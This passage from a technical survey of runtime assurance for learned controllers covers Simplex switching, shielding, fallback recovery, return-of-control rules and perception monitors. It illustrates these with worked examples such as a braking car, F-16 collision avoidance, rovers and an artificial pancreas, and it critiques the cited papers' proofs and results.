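Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. A motionless upright pole falls at the slightest push, so the backup set must also include states near that position. He used a simple feedback controller and computed a region around the upright position in which the controller keeps the pole up.

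Bastani trained the learned policy on runs of 200 steps, and it was safe at that length without any protection. On runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unprotected policy visited were safe, while the protected version was safe throughout in both tests. A version with no recovery policy was also safe, but it hardly moved because it could never leave the backup set. Bastani computed that set using a polynomial approximation of the cart's motion, so the proof does not strictly cover this experiment. He acknowledges this limitation for such approximations.

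### Computing every possible future

A single simulation is not enough if wind or an uneven road can push the plant off its predicted course. The module then needs a reachable set for each time, containing every state the plant could be in at that time. It checks that no set before the last contains a bad state and that the last set lies within the backup set. The computed sets may be too large, but they must not leave out a possible state.

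Mehmood and colleagues timed this computation for seven simulated robots with 28 state variables in total. A disturbance could change each position and velocity component by up to 0.02 per step. The computation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, but the robots' motion was linear, which makes reachable sets much easier to compute. In 2021, Mehmood and colleagues considered the problem intractable for large nonlinear systems.

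Reachable sets also grow with time. Over 12 steps of 0.3 seconds, these small disturbances can add up to a position error of about 0.64 along each axis. Two robots could therefore end up about 1.3 closer together than planned, which is most of the required separation of 1.7. The sets grow this much because the robots follow a fixed list of commands. A fallback that corrects its course would keep the sets smaller.

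*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends Bastani's method to random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model, learned from data, that predicts the plant's behaviour and gives a range for each prediction. The shield accepts a state if the fallback can recover from it with high probability. Learning the model removes the need for an exact one, but the guarantee is only probabilistic, and the checks take up most of the training time if the shield runs at every step.

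### Black-Box Simplex

In the Black-Box Simplex Architecture of Mehmood and colleagues, the fallback does not need a proof either. In its place is a planner that proposes sequences of commands, and the decision module always stores one sequence that it has already checked. Each step works as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. The planner proposes a sequence that starts with this command and then tries to bring the system to safety.
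3. The module checks whether the sequence is permanently safe. If it is, the module stores it in place of the old one. If not, the module keeps the old one.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the plant and deletes it from the sequence. When only one command is left, the module repeats it forever.

A sequence of commands is permanently safe if, under every disturbance in the model, the system stays safe while carrying out the sequence and then while repeating the last command forever.

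Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with 16 m of free road, and the learned policy proposes keeping its speed. The planner adds four half-second braking commands and a final command to stay stopped. The whole sequence takes 15 m, so the module accepts it and the car moves 5 m. At the next step, the learned policy again proposes keeping speed, but the new sequence would also need 15 m and the car has only 11 m left. The module rejects the new sequence and carries out the stored braking commands, which stop the car with 1 m to spare.

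The system must start with a permanently safe sequence, and the module replaces the stored sequence only with another permanently safe one. Once the first command of such a sequence has been executed, the rest is permanently safe from the next state. The plant therefore stays safe whatever the learned policy and the planner output. If a check takes too long, the module uses the stored sequence for that step and can accept a new one later.

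A module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem showing that the learned policy always keeps control if each of its commands leaves some permanently safe sequence available, the planner finds such a sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every such sequence.

Miller and colleagues classify Black-Box Simplex as safe only if the fallback can recover from every safe state. The safety theorem does not require this condition, because the module checks what happens after the sequence ends. Their objection would apply to a module that checked only for collisions during the sequence.

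### Robots and aircraft that cross a circle

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that start on a circle and must each reach the opposite side. The planner and the controller standing in for the learned policy both used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead by optimization. The researchers made both unreliable by cutting the optimization short. With seven robots, the planner produced an unsafe sequence at step 11, and the stored sequence brought the robots to safety. With twelve, the module rejected proposals ten times, but every robot reached its target. No two robots came closer than 1.724, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

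The module's test for these robots has a gap. It requires the robots to keep their distance during the sequence, then checks that their straight-line paths afterward do not cross. Two robots on parallel lines 1 unit apart pass this check, but if the one behind is faster, it will overtake the other at a distance of 1, which violates the distance requirement. This did not happen in the reported runs, but it shows that the proof also depends on how the module decides that a sequence is permanently safe.

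The second case study, on F-16 aircraft, uses a better test. The aircraft must finish their sequence nearly level, and the distance between every pair must have been growing for several seconds. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed and the distance between them is growing, it will keep growing. Adding the same condition would fix the robots' test.

In this simulation, the aircraft head for the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The planner is a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had compressed the original system's tables into these networks without proving that the result prevents collisions, and its design was for two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues made each aircraft respond to the nearest threat. They compared using the networks directly with using them as the planner in Black-Box Simplex, where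 the module required a separation of 1,500 feet:

| Aircraft | Circle diameter (feet) | Closest distance, networks alone (feet) | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 90,000 | collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended routes. With 15 aircraft, the group flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

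The results do not show that the module could decide fast enough in real flight. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and an aircraft on the larger circle takes about 56 seconds to reach the centre. Simulating 15 aircraft for that long would take about 15 seconds on one processor, but the module had to decide every two seconds. If the check is late, the aircraft stay safe but follow their stored sequence, which initially has them fly in circles forever. The simulation also included no wind, and a single module commanded every aircraft.

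### One fallback compared with a shield

An avoid shield's maximal winning region is computed over all policies, so it contains the recoverable region of any single fallback and may be larger. Checking a single fallback takes less computation but is more restrictive.

For the car that drives straight at a wall, the two regions are equal, since no policy can do better than full braking. They differ if the car can steer around the obstacle. Suppose it must move 2 m sideways and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². The move takes about 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 18 m, whereas braking from that speed takes 40 m. A fallback scheme based on braking therefore has to intervene at distances where a shield that accounts for steering would still leave the learned policy in control.

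A designer can narrow this difference by adding fallbacks. The module can then leave the learned policy in control until the last workable fallback is about to become unavailable, and switch to that one. Hobbs and colleagues report that a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. Auto GCAS, the system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot, has only one.

Even with only one recovery manoeuvre, a system that switches late is more acceptable to pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers did not count a recovery as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn the system off.

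Fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft may have to avoid the ground and another aircraft at the same time, and the best manoeuvre for avoiding one may increase the danger from the other. The system can check every manoeuvre against all dangers together, but this is expensive to develop. Dealing with the most urgent danger first is simpler but may, for instance, take the aircraft into a no-fly zone.

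The switching rule can also block safe behaviour. In another example by Miller and colleagues, the learned policy leaves the recoverable region for one step and always returns by itself, but the fallback would crash from there. The rule therefore never lets the learned policy act, although using it all the time would be safe. The module could allow this behaviour only by relying on the learned policy to return, and the guarantee would then depend on that policy.

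Miller and colleagues instead train a network to decide when to switch. The network receives a reward for each step in which the learned policy acts and a large penalty for entering a bad state. For runs of 400 steps, their formula sets the penalty at about 1,500 times the reward for one step. They prove that an optimal switching policy under this penalty is safe if a safe one exists. Their networks kept the system safe in all reported tests and often used the learned policy over 50% more than the lookahead modules did. But training does not guarantee an optimal policy, so the trained networks are not proven safe.

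### Fallbacks that are not safe everywhere

Whether stopping is a safe fallback, as many designs assume, depends on the surroundings. Suppose a car on a motorway brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s², and another car follows 20 m behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide, because the delay adds 30 m to the rear car's stopping distance. A model that contains only the road ahead would classify this fallback as safe, so the model has to include the traffic behind. The fallback may also have to brake more gently, which requires more room in front. A car that stops without a collision may still be in a dangerous place. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a sequence that steers a car to the side of the road before stopping, or flies a drone to the nearest emergency landing site.

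An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its backup set has to consist of movements it can repeat. Hobbs and colleagues mention circles for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft. A slight push can take the vehicle off such a path, so the fallback must also steer it back. An aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs out, so the designer must also add a fuel limit and a landing plan, like the rover's rule for returning to its charging station, or ensure that a person can take over in time.

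A fallback can itself be dangerous in some situations. Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Its designers ranked "do no harm" as the first requirement, "do not interfere" as the second and "prevent collisions" as the third. In the excluded situations, the pilot flies without this protection. If a learned policy replaces the pilot, the designer needs a different fallback for each of these situations or has to keep the aircraft out of them.

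## Returning control to the learned policy

Phan and colleagues report that in the original Simplex designs, an experimental controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This suited software upgrades, because a rejected command pointed to a bug and the old controller could run the plant as before while engineers looked for it.

A learned policy may make mistakes in only a few unusual states, and its fallback may be unable to do the job for long. Phan and colleagues simulate an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The fallback switches off the insulin pump, which guards against an overdose, but a patient cannot go without insulin indefinitely. If the learned policy can resume, the fallback also doesn't have to perform the task well, so engineers can keep it simple.

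### A car in fog

Suppose the braking car from the last section drives through fog and can see 17.35 m of road. An obstacle could stand just beyond that distance, so the module treats only the visible stretch as free. It checks every 0.5 seconds, and the learned policy always accelerates at 2 m/s².

At 10 m/s, the switching test requires exactly 17.35 m, so the learned policy may act. At the next check, the car is moving at 11 m/s and the test requires 20.15 m, so the fallback brakes. The car slows to 8.5 m/s and passes the test again. If passing the test is enough to return control, the learned policy takes over and accelerates. The speeds at successive checks are 10, 11, 8.5, 9.5, 10.5, 8, 9 and 10 m/s, and the cycle repeats.

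Control changes four times every 3.5 seconds, and the car brakes fully twice in that time. If the learned policy could accelerate as hard as the fallback can brake, control could change at every check. The car never violates the safety requirement, but it is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for vehicles behind it.

A designer can reduce the switching in several ways:

- **A wider margin for return.** Suppose the module returns control only at 5 m/s or less, where the switching test requires just 6.35 m. Control then changes about a third as often.
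- **A minimum time in fallback.** If the fallback always keeps control for at least two seconds, the car slows from 11 m/s to 1 m/s before the learned policy resumes. This needs no model, but it also delays the return when the danger passes quickly.
- **A forecast.** The module simulates the learned policy and returns control only if the policy would not trigger another switch within, say, ten checks. This car gets control back only after it has stopped, because from any higher speed the policy would trigger a switch within that time. With a forecast of eleven checks, the learned policy doesn't resume until the fog lifts.

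None of these conditions corrects the learned policy, which still accelerates in fog. They only limit how often its mistake interrupts the drive.

### Why a stricter return is still safe

The safety proof in the last section requires that, at every check, either the learned policy passes the switching test or the fallback acts. An extra condition on returning control only makes the fallback act at some checks where the learned policy would have passed. The system therefore stays in the recoverable region even if the forecast is wrong or the minimum time is badly chosen. However, the extra condition reduces performance, and if it is too strict, the learned policy may never regain control.

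This argument holds only if the module also tests the first learned action after a return. In Phan and colleagues' switching logic, the module hands control back as soon as the return condition holds, without testing that action. They therefore require a return condition that rules out an immediate switch back to the fallback. A designer can avoid this restriction by testing every learned action.

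### The Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan and colleagues use a ten-step forecast for the artificial pancreas and a pendulum balanced on a cart. For a rover that drives among obstacles, they use a margin. Their general formula for the margin uses the distance to the farthest state that would trigger a switch, but it should use the distance to the nearest. The condition they use for the rover does not have this error.

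At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over when the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle is below 0.41 m, which covers 0.2 m of braking, a required gap of 0.2 m and 0.01 m for the blind spots between sensors. The learned policy resumes only when the distance is at least 0.81 m. The rover takes five time steps to travel the extra 0.4 m at full speed, so at least four steps pass before another switch is possible.

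A rover that only braked would stay too close to the obstacle to meet this condition. The fallback therefore stops the rover, turns it to a random safe heading and drives it until the learned policy can resume.

Meanwhile, the training module adds random noise to each action the learned policy proposes and simulates the result for one step. The rover's policy loses 20,000 points for an action that would have triggered a switch and earns 10,000 for reaching the target. The module never trains the policy on the fallback's actions, because the policy might then imitate the fallback and perform worse.

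In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the fallback took over in 456. It had control for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 seconds per affected run, and the module updated the learned policy once per step. Phan and colleagues then tested successive versions of the policy without a fallback, ending a run whenever it would have triggered a switch. For comparison, they also gave the original policy more of its ordinary training. The table shows the results from the same 1,000 starting points:

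| Version of the learned policy | Triggered a switch | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After about 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million more ordinary updates | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining achieved more with 71,000 updates than ordinary training did with 3 million. Phan and colleagues attribute this to retraining's concentration on states near the switching boundary, where the policy makes its mistakes, whereas ordinary training starts from random positions. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, and the best version still triggered a switch in 8 of 1,000 runs, so the rover needs its fallback.

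The artificial pancreas had to keep blood glucose from falling below 4 mmol/L. A state is recoverable if glucose stays above this level once the pump is off. Phan and colleagues stopped the initial training early to get a poor policy. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. In a separate test without a fallback, the initial policy reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained policy in none. The average reward rose from 824 to 2,402.

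The initial policy was so poor that this result is weak evidence of how much retraining would improve a well-trained one. The simulated patient also follows a simple linear model, with no insulin needed for meals, and the controller sees the patient's full state. The paper reports 61 retraining updates, which is inconsistent with its statement that 250 runs led to retraining.

### Learning when to switch

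The learned switching rule of Miller and colleagues does not need a separate return condition because its neural network chooses between the controllers at every step.

The safety proof depends on how the penalty for entering a bad state compares with the rewards for using the learned policy. If *r* is the largest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, the penalty is

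*r* / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

The total discounted reward cannot exceed *r*/(1 − γ). Dividing by γⁿ makes the penalty outweigh that total even if the bad state comes almost *n* steps later. An unsafe switching policy therefore always has a negative total, while a safe one has a total of at least zero.

In the proof, *n* is the number of states, which would make the penalty unmanageable for a realistic system. The experiments use the length of a run instead. If the system's behaviour involves chance, the formula also divides by the probability of the least likely path. With a smallest transition probability of 0.1 and runs of 400 steps, this division could make the penalty 10⁴⁰⁰ times as large, which is too big for ordinary computer arithmetic.

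Miller and colleagues compared their rule with a lookahead module based on reachable sets. The table gives the share of time for which each left the unverified controller in charge, averaged over 100 runs:

| Task | Learned rule | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader on a circular path | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
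| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned rule did worse on two of the five tasks, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that its training could be improved. Neither method broke a safety limit in these runs, but 100 safe runs cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%.

The reward also does not discourage rapid switching. A designer could add a small reward for keeping the same controller in charge and include the current controller's identity in the network's inputs. To keep the safety proof valid, the designer could let the network decide only when to return control and still apply the ordinary switching test to every learned action.

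### Several fallbacks

A designer with several fallbacks can start the recovery with one that works from many states, then switch to a faster one to finish it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) does this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a planned path. The robot's two fallbacks are the same path-following program with target speeds of 1 m/s and 1.5 m/s. The slower one can recover from more states.

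Before the robot starts, a program divides the possible path curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, it computes the set of positions and headings from which a fallback can bring the robot back to a small region around the path without exceeding the 1 m limit. This took about 100 minutes for each fallback setting. As the robot drives, the module estimates which curvatures lie ahead and intersects only the sets for those curvatures. The intersection is larger than a set valid for every curvature, so the learned policy has more room on a gentle bend.

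The switching rules work as follows:

1. The learned policy keeps control if the predicted state lies in the region of at least one fallback.
2. If no region contains it, the fallback that most recently passed the test takes over.
3. During recovery, the module may change to a fallback with a shorter maximum recovery time, once the robot is in that fallback's region. It never changes back during the same recovery, so the fallbacks cannot alternate.
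4. The learned policy resumes when V ≤ αc, where V measures the deviation from the path, c marks the edge of the small region around it, and α sets an extra margin.

Simulations with α at 0.8, 0.9 and 1 showed no systematic difference. Setting α = 1 removes the extra margin, but the small region is already well inside the switching boundary. This suggests that a separate margin adds little when the return region is far from the boundary.

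In the paper's pseudocode, the module executes the first learned command after control returns to the learned policy without testing it. Jäger and colleagues justify free switching inside the small region by arguing that V decreases there, but they have shown this decrease only for the fallbacks. Each command lasts only 0.05 seconds, so the risk is probably small, and testing the first command would remove it.

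In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, a fault reversed the learned controller's steering for three seconds. The robot stayed within 1 m of the path in all 1,000 runs of each setup. Before the module switched, the robot drifted an average of 0.44 m from the path with both fallbacks, 0.41 m with only the slower one, and 0.39 m with only the faster one.

The real robot slips and responds with a delay, which the equations leave out. Jäger and colleagues compensated by making the module predict further ahead before each decision. The table gives the largest deviation from the path, in metres, on circular tracks with the same kind of fault:

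| Prediction time | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

With a prediction time of 0.5 seconds, each fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but the combination exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues attribute these violations to direct switches to the faster fallback. Each additional fallback adds another region that may be wrong, and rule 1 lets the learned policy continue if any one fallback's check passes. According to the paper's abstract, the architecture "maintains safety under fault injection", but on the real robot this held for every setup only at the longest prediction time.

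They then used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with both fallbacks and a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban track, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m, and the fallbacks took control about once per run, for about a second. The module's decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most in the earlier circular tests, well within the 50 milliseconds available.

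### Recovering without getting stuck

If a robot's fallback stops it in front of an obstacle, the learned policy may propose driving forward again, and the fallback will stop it again. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) address this in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the fallback's action with one from a planner. They measure the problem by *recovery regret*, the expected reward lost by taking the fallback's action instead of the best one.

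Like Bastani's model predictive shielding, their method tests each learned action by simulating the fallback from the next state. If the action fails this test, a planner searches for a short sequence of actions that earns as much reward as possible. The fallback must be able to recover from every state along the way, so the planner's choices are as safe as the fallback's. If the planner finds no such sequence, the fallback acts.

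A short plan could lead the robot around an obstacle on the wrong side, so the planner adds the learned policy's estimate of the reward after the plan ends. In one example, both routes around an obstacle look equally good within the planning horizon, but a puddle lies beyond that horizon on the right. The estimate accounts for the puddle, so the planner goes left. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the bound on recovery regret shrinks exponentially as plans get longer, although the planning effort also grows exponentially.

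On 13 test tasks, the safeguard intervened 76% less often than it did with Bastani's method, and returns after training were 29% higher. The proof assumes a known, deterministic model.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, by Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli, drops that assumption by learning a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions are less certain where data are scarce. Control returns to the learned policy as soon as one of its actions passes the recovery check from the last section, with no extra condition to prevent frequent switching.

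The method adds up the risk allowed at each step to bound the risk of a whole run. For the ten test tasks, the guaranteed probability of a safe run was between 90% and 99%, provided that the learned model's uncertainty ranges are accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli observed no violations on any task at the end of training. Violations did occur early in training, before the model had enough data, so the method does not protect a real machine from the outset.

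Their comparison also includes a separate test of the planner, on a task with an obstacle in an awkward place. Banerjee and colleagues' method scored 20.2, Bastani's scored −1.8, and the Gaussian-process method scored 22.9. The gap between the first two supports the claim that planning helps, though the scores varied widely over only five training runs.

In Goodall and Belardinelli's hardest task, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward. The fallback's proven region was too small for any learned action to pass the test, so the fallback had control at every step. It kept the robot from falling and collected the full reward for staying upright. No return condition can give control back to the learned policy here, and the designer would need a better fallback or a larger proven region.

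### What a fallback does to training

When a fallback steps in during training, the designer must choose which action the program records, as with a shield that corrects actions. Recording only the fallback's action credits the reward to the action that earned it, but gives the policy no example of its own mistake.

Phan and colleagues tested this on the pendulum with two learning algorithms, each trained for a million steps. When they recorded the fallback's actions in place of dangerous proposals, the resulting policies proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Replacing dangerous proposals with random safe actions also failed in every run. When they instead recorded the dangerous proposals with a penalty, the policies proposed no unrecoverable actions in 1,000 runs. However, the penalized version also ended each training run at the first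 dangerous proposal, while the others continued, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

Banerjee and colleagues both store the rejected proposal with a large penalty and let the policy learn from the planner's recovery. The planner's actions are better examples than an ordinary fallback's because they also make progress on the task.

Goodall and Belardinelli instead train the policy inside the learned model with no fallback, where its mistakes cause no harm. A simulated run ends at the first unsafe state, and the policy receives no further reward from it. At the end of training, the policy was still unsafe without the fallback, so this approach does not remove the need for one either.

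In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, the broadest study of these choices, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, repeating each setup with ten random seeds. They varied whether the agent received penalties and whether it was told the corrected action, and compared Simplex switching with filters that change an unsafe action as little as possible. After training, they tested every agent 100 times, with and without the safeguard, to find out whether the agent had come to depend on it.

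They conclude that training with a safeguard always risks making the agent dependent on it. Simplex switching with a region computed in advance helped learning most. The benefit was greater for PPO, which learns from actions chosen by its current policy, than for SAC, which can also learn from older data. A well-designed reward was essential in any case. The agents saw the full state, so these results may not carry over to agents that see only part of it.

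Hamilton and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier comparisons of safe learning methods. In some, the safe agents had started from easier positions or were the only ones whose settings had been tuned. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for such differences. This is a reason to be cautious about performance gains that developers report for their own methods, including those in this section.

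Training with a safeguard can still produce a better policy. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Training without the safeguard's override and its penalty shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 on three simulated tasks. The experiment removed both at once, so it does not show which mattered.

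In the same paper, a policy for balancing a pendulum relied heavily on the safeguard. When the researchers fixed the waiting time and let the policy learn only the commands, the safeguard overrode it on 80.6% of steps. The pendulum would stay balanced in a test with the safeguard on, even though the trusted controller was doing most of the balancing. To detect this, a designer can count interventions and test the policy in a simulator with the safeguard off.

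## Switching when the state is only estimated

The switching tests described so far compare the system's exact state with a fallback's recoverable region. With imperfect sensors, the decision module can only narrow the state down to a set of possibilities, and a fallback that works from the most likely state may fail from another in the set.

### One fallback for every possible state

Call the set of possible states B. For a system with finitely many states, B is the belief support. For a car, it might contain every combination of speed and distance that fits the sensor readings. The learned policy may act until the next check only if both of these conditions hold:

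- From every state in B, the system stays safe until the next check, whatever the learned policy does.
- A single fallback can keep the system safe from every state it could be in at the next check, using only the observations that will still be available.

The safety proof for known states still holds when the state is only estimated, because the true state is always in B. New observations can only remove states from the predicted set, so a fallback that works for every state in that set also works for those that remain. It still works if a sensor fails and no states are removed.

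A shield has to store whole supports, but the recoverable region of a single fallback can remain a set of states. The fallback responds only to observations, so its behavior does not depend on the module's state estimate, and it is safe from a set of states if it is safe from each state in the set. The module therefore checks that the whole predicted set lies inside the recoverable region. With two fallbacks, the predicted set must lie entirely inside one fallback's region, not just inside the union of the two.

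If a sensor's errors have no firm limit, the designer can use the conformal sets discussed earlier as B, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

### The braking car with measurement errors

Suppose the braking car's distance reading may be off by up to 2 m and its speed reading by up to 1 m/s. When the measured speed is 10 m/s, the true speed may be 11 m/s, which requires 20.15 m of free road. The wall may also be 2 m closer than measured, so the learned policy can keep control only if the measured distance is at least 22.15 m, compared with 17.35 m for exact measurements.

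The extra distance grows with speed, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed:

| Measured speed | Required, exact readings | Required, readings with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6.35 m | 10.15 m |
| 10 m/s | 17.35 m | 22.15 m |
| 20 m/s | 54.35 m | 61.15 m |
| 30 m/s | 111.35 m | 120.15 m |

A module that ignored the errors would let the learned policy act when the measured distance to the wall is 17.35 m. In the worst case, the car is actually 15.35 m from the wall and moving at 11 m/s. If the learned policy accelerates until the next check and the fallback then brakes fully, the car hits the wall at about 6.9 m/s.

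Using earlier readings can reduce the margin. Suppose the car measures 28 m and 10 m/s, holds its speed for half a second, and then measures 22 m and 10 m/s. Based on the second distance reading alone, the true distance could be 20 m, which is too short. But the car started at least 26 m away and covered at most 5.5 m, so it has at least 20.5 m left, and the learned policy may continue. This is the same update as for a belief support.

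Full braking suits this test well because it needs no measurement of distance or speed.

### Two traps

A fallback may depend on the sensor that has failed. For example, an aircraft might use a camera to taxi along a runway, with a fallback that steers it back to the centre line. If the fallback gets its position from the same camera, rain on the lens disables both controllers. The proof of the recoverable region must therefore hold for any output from the failed sensor.

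The other trap arises when two possible states need different fallbacks. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a box on the road, and glare prevents the camera from showing whether the box is on the left or the right. The safe direction to swerve depends on which side the box is on. As calculated earlier, a swerve takes about 18 m, while braking takes 40 m. At 25 m, each possible state has a fallback that works, but no single fallback works for both. A module that checked each state separately would leave the learned policy in control until it was too late to brake.

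The module can avoid this by switching while braking still works. Alternatively, the designer can add a sensor for the fallback to use. If a radar reliably locates the box from 20 m away, the single policy "drive straight until the radar shows the box, then swerve to the other side" covers both states, with only 2 m, or a tenth of a second, to spare.

### Planning a fallback that does not need the camera

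*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) applies these ideas to robots that estimate their state with a neural network. The designer sets a limit on the network's error in normal conditions, but outside those conditions the error may be arbitrarily large. The fallback may use only other measurements, such as a drone's speed and tilt, which the method assumes are exact.

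The designer also specifies a *recovery set*, a set of safe states in which a simple policy can keep the robot without the network. For a drone, this might be the set of states in which it has landed on a field. At each step, the controller computes two plans by optimization, one for the task and one for the fallback, subject to these constraints:

- Both plans start with the same command.
- The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, from every state within the error limit and under every disturbance in the model.
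- The robot stays safe along the way.

If a monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the robot continues with the stored fallback plan. It cannot compute a new one, because its latest estimate may be wrong. Black-Box Simplex also stores a plan, but its module knows the state.

Two drone simulations, both with a perfect monitor, show why the robot must prepare the fallback before the fault. In the first, a drone landing by vision lost its position estimate. A controller that assumed the estimate was always reliable crashed, while one with a stored fallback flew back up. In the second, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a busy road. A drone with a prepared fallback slowed down and kept the option of landing on the near side until it had a plan that reached the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after the fault came down on the forbidden strip.

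### Detecting unfamiliar images

A real monitor has to infer from the input whether the network's estimate is reliable. For a taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it on images taken on clear mornings, so it tends to be less accurate at reconstructing unfamiliar images, such as those of heavy rain. A large reconstruction error triggers the alarm.

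To set the alarm threshold, they recorded runs in which the true position was known and noted the reconstruction error when the position estimate first exceeded its limit. Using only this first moment avoids the problem that successive images in a run resemble each other. If *n* of the recorded runs contain such a fault, the probability of a safe run is at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D,

where δ is a risk level that the designer picks and D measures how much the faults in use differ from the recorded ones. D is zero if the designer records the runs with the same controller and the same mix of conditions. Even then, a 90% guarantee requires more than nine recorded faults, and a 99.9% guarantee more than 999. With fewer, the monitor has to raise an alarm all the time. The proof also assumes that the model of the robot's motion is correct and that a fallback plan exists at the start.

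In the simulation, the aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The normal error limits were 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading. An aircraft that seems centred and straight may therefore be 1.3 m off the centre line and pointing 7 degrees away from it. If it brakes in a straight line, it must stop within about 39 m to stay within the 6 m limit.

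Without protection, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs in which rain started after 20 seconds. Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs to calibrate the monitor and 900 to test it. With a guarantee of 90%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have left the runway. The network had needed 40,000 labelled images for training, so calibration took far less data than retraining would have.

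After an alarm, this method never returns control to the learned system. The calibration covers only the first fault in a run, so it gives no assurance that the monitor would detect a second. A designer who wants the aircraft to resume taxiing needs another way to establish its position, such as a person or an independent sensor, and new evidence on whether the monitor detects later faults.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a perception system output "unknown" or a degraded status when its operating assumptions fail. The decision module can then enlarge B or switch to the fallback.

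### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 steps is dangerous, and a monitor detects 95% of dangerous steps but also raises an alarm in 2% of safe ones. In 100,000 steps, the monitor detects 95 of the 100 dangerous steps and raises 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900, so only about 1 alarm in 22 is real.

At ten checks per second, a 2% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every five seconds. If the fallback never returns control, the learned policy has a 13% chance of staying in control through ten safe seconds. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

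False alarms can also make the system less safe if the fallback is itself risky, as sudden braking on a motorway is. Let *p* be the probability that an undetected danger causes an accident and *q* the probability that a switch to the fallback causes one. On average, the monitor prevents 95*p* accidents and causes 2,093*q*, so it reduces accidents only if *q* is less than about *p*/22.

A designer could require three alarms in a row before switching. If errors at successive checks were independent, this would nearly eliminate false alarms but lower the detection rate to 86%. But successive images are similar, so a reflection that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. Waiting for three alarms also means the learned policy could act for 0.3 seconds before the fallback took over. Even with exact measurements, the car at 10 m/s would then need 14.3 m of free road instead of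 11.4 m.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common danger is, so a test with frequent danger can make a monitor look better than it will be in use. Sinha and colleagues deliberately included snow and rain in their simulation. At an airport with mostly clear weather, a larger share of the alarms would be false, even if the monitor worked equally well.

### Safety filters inside a learned world model

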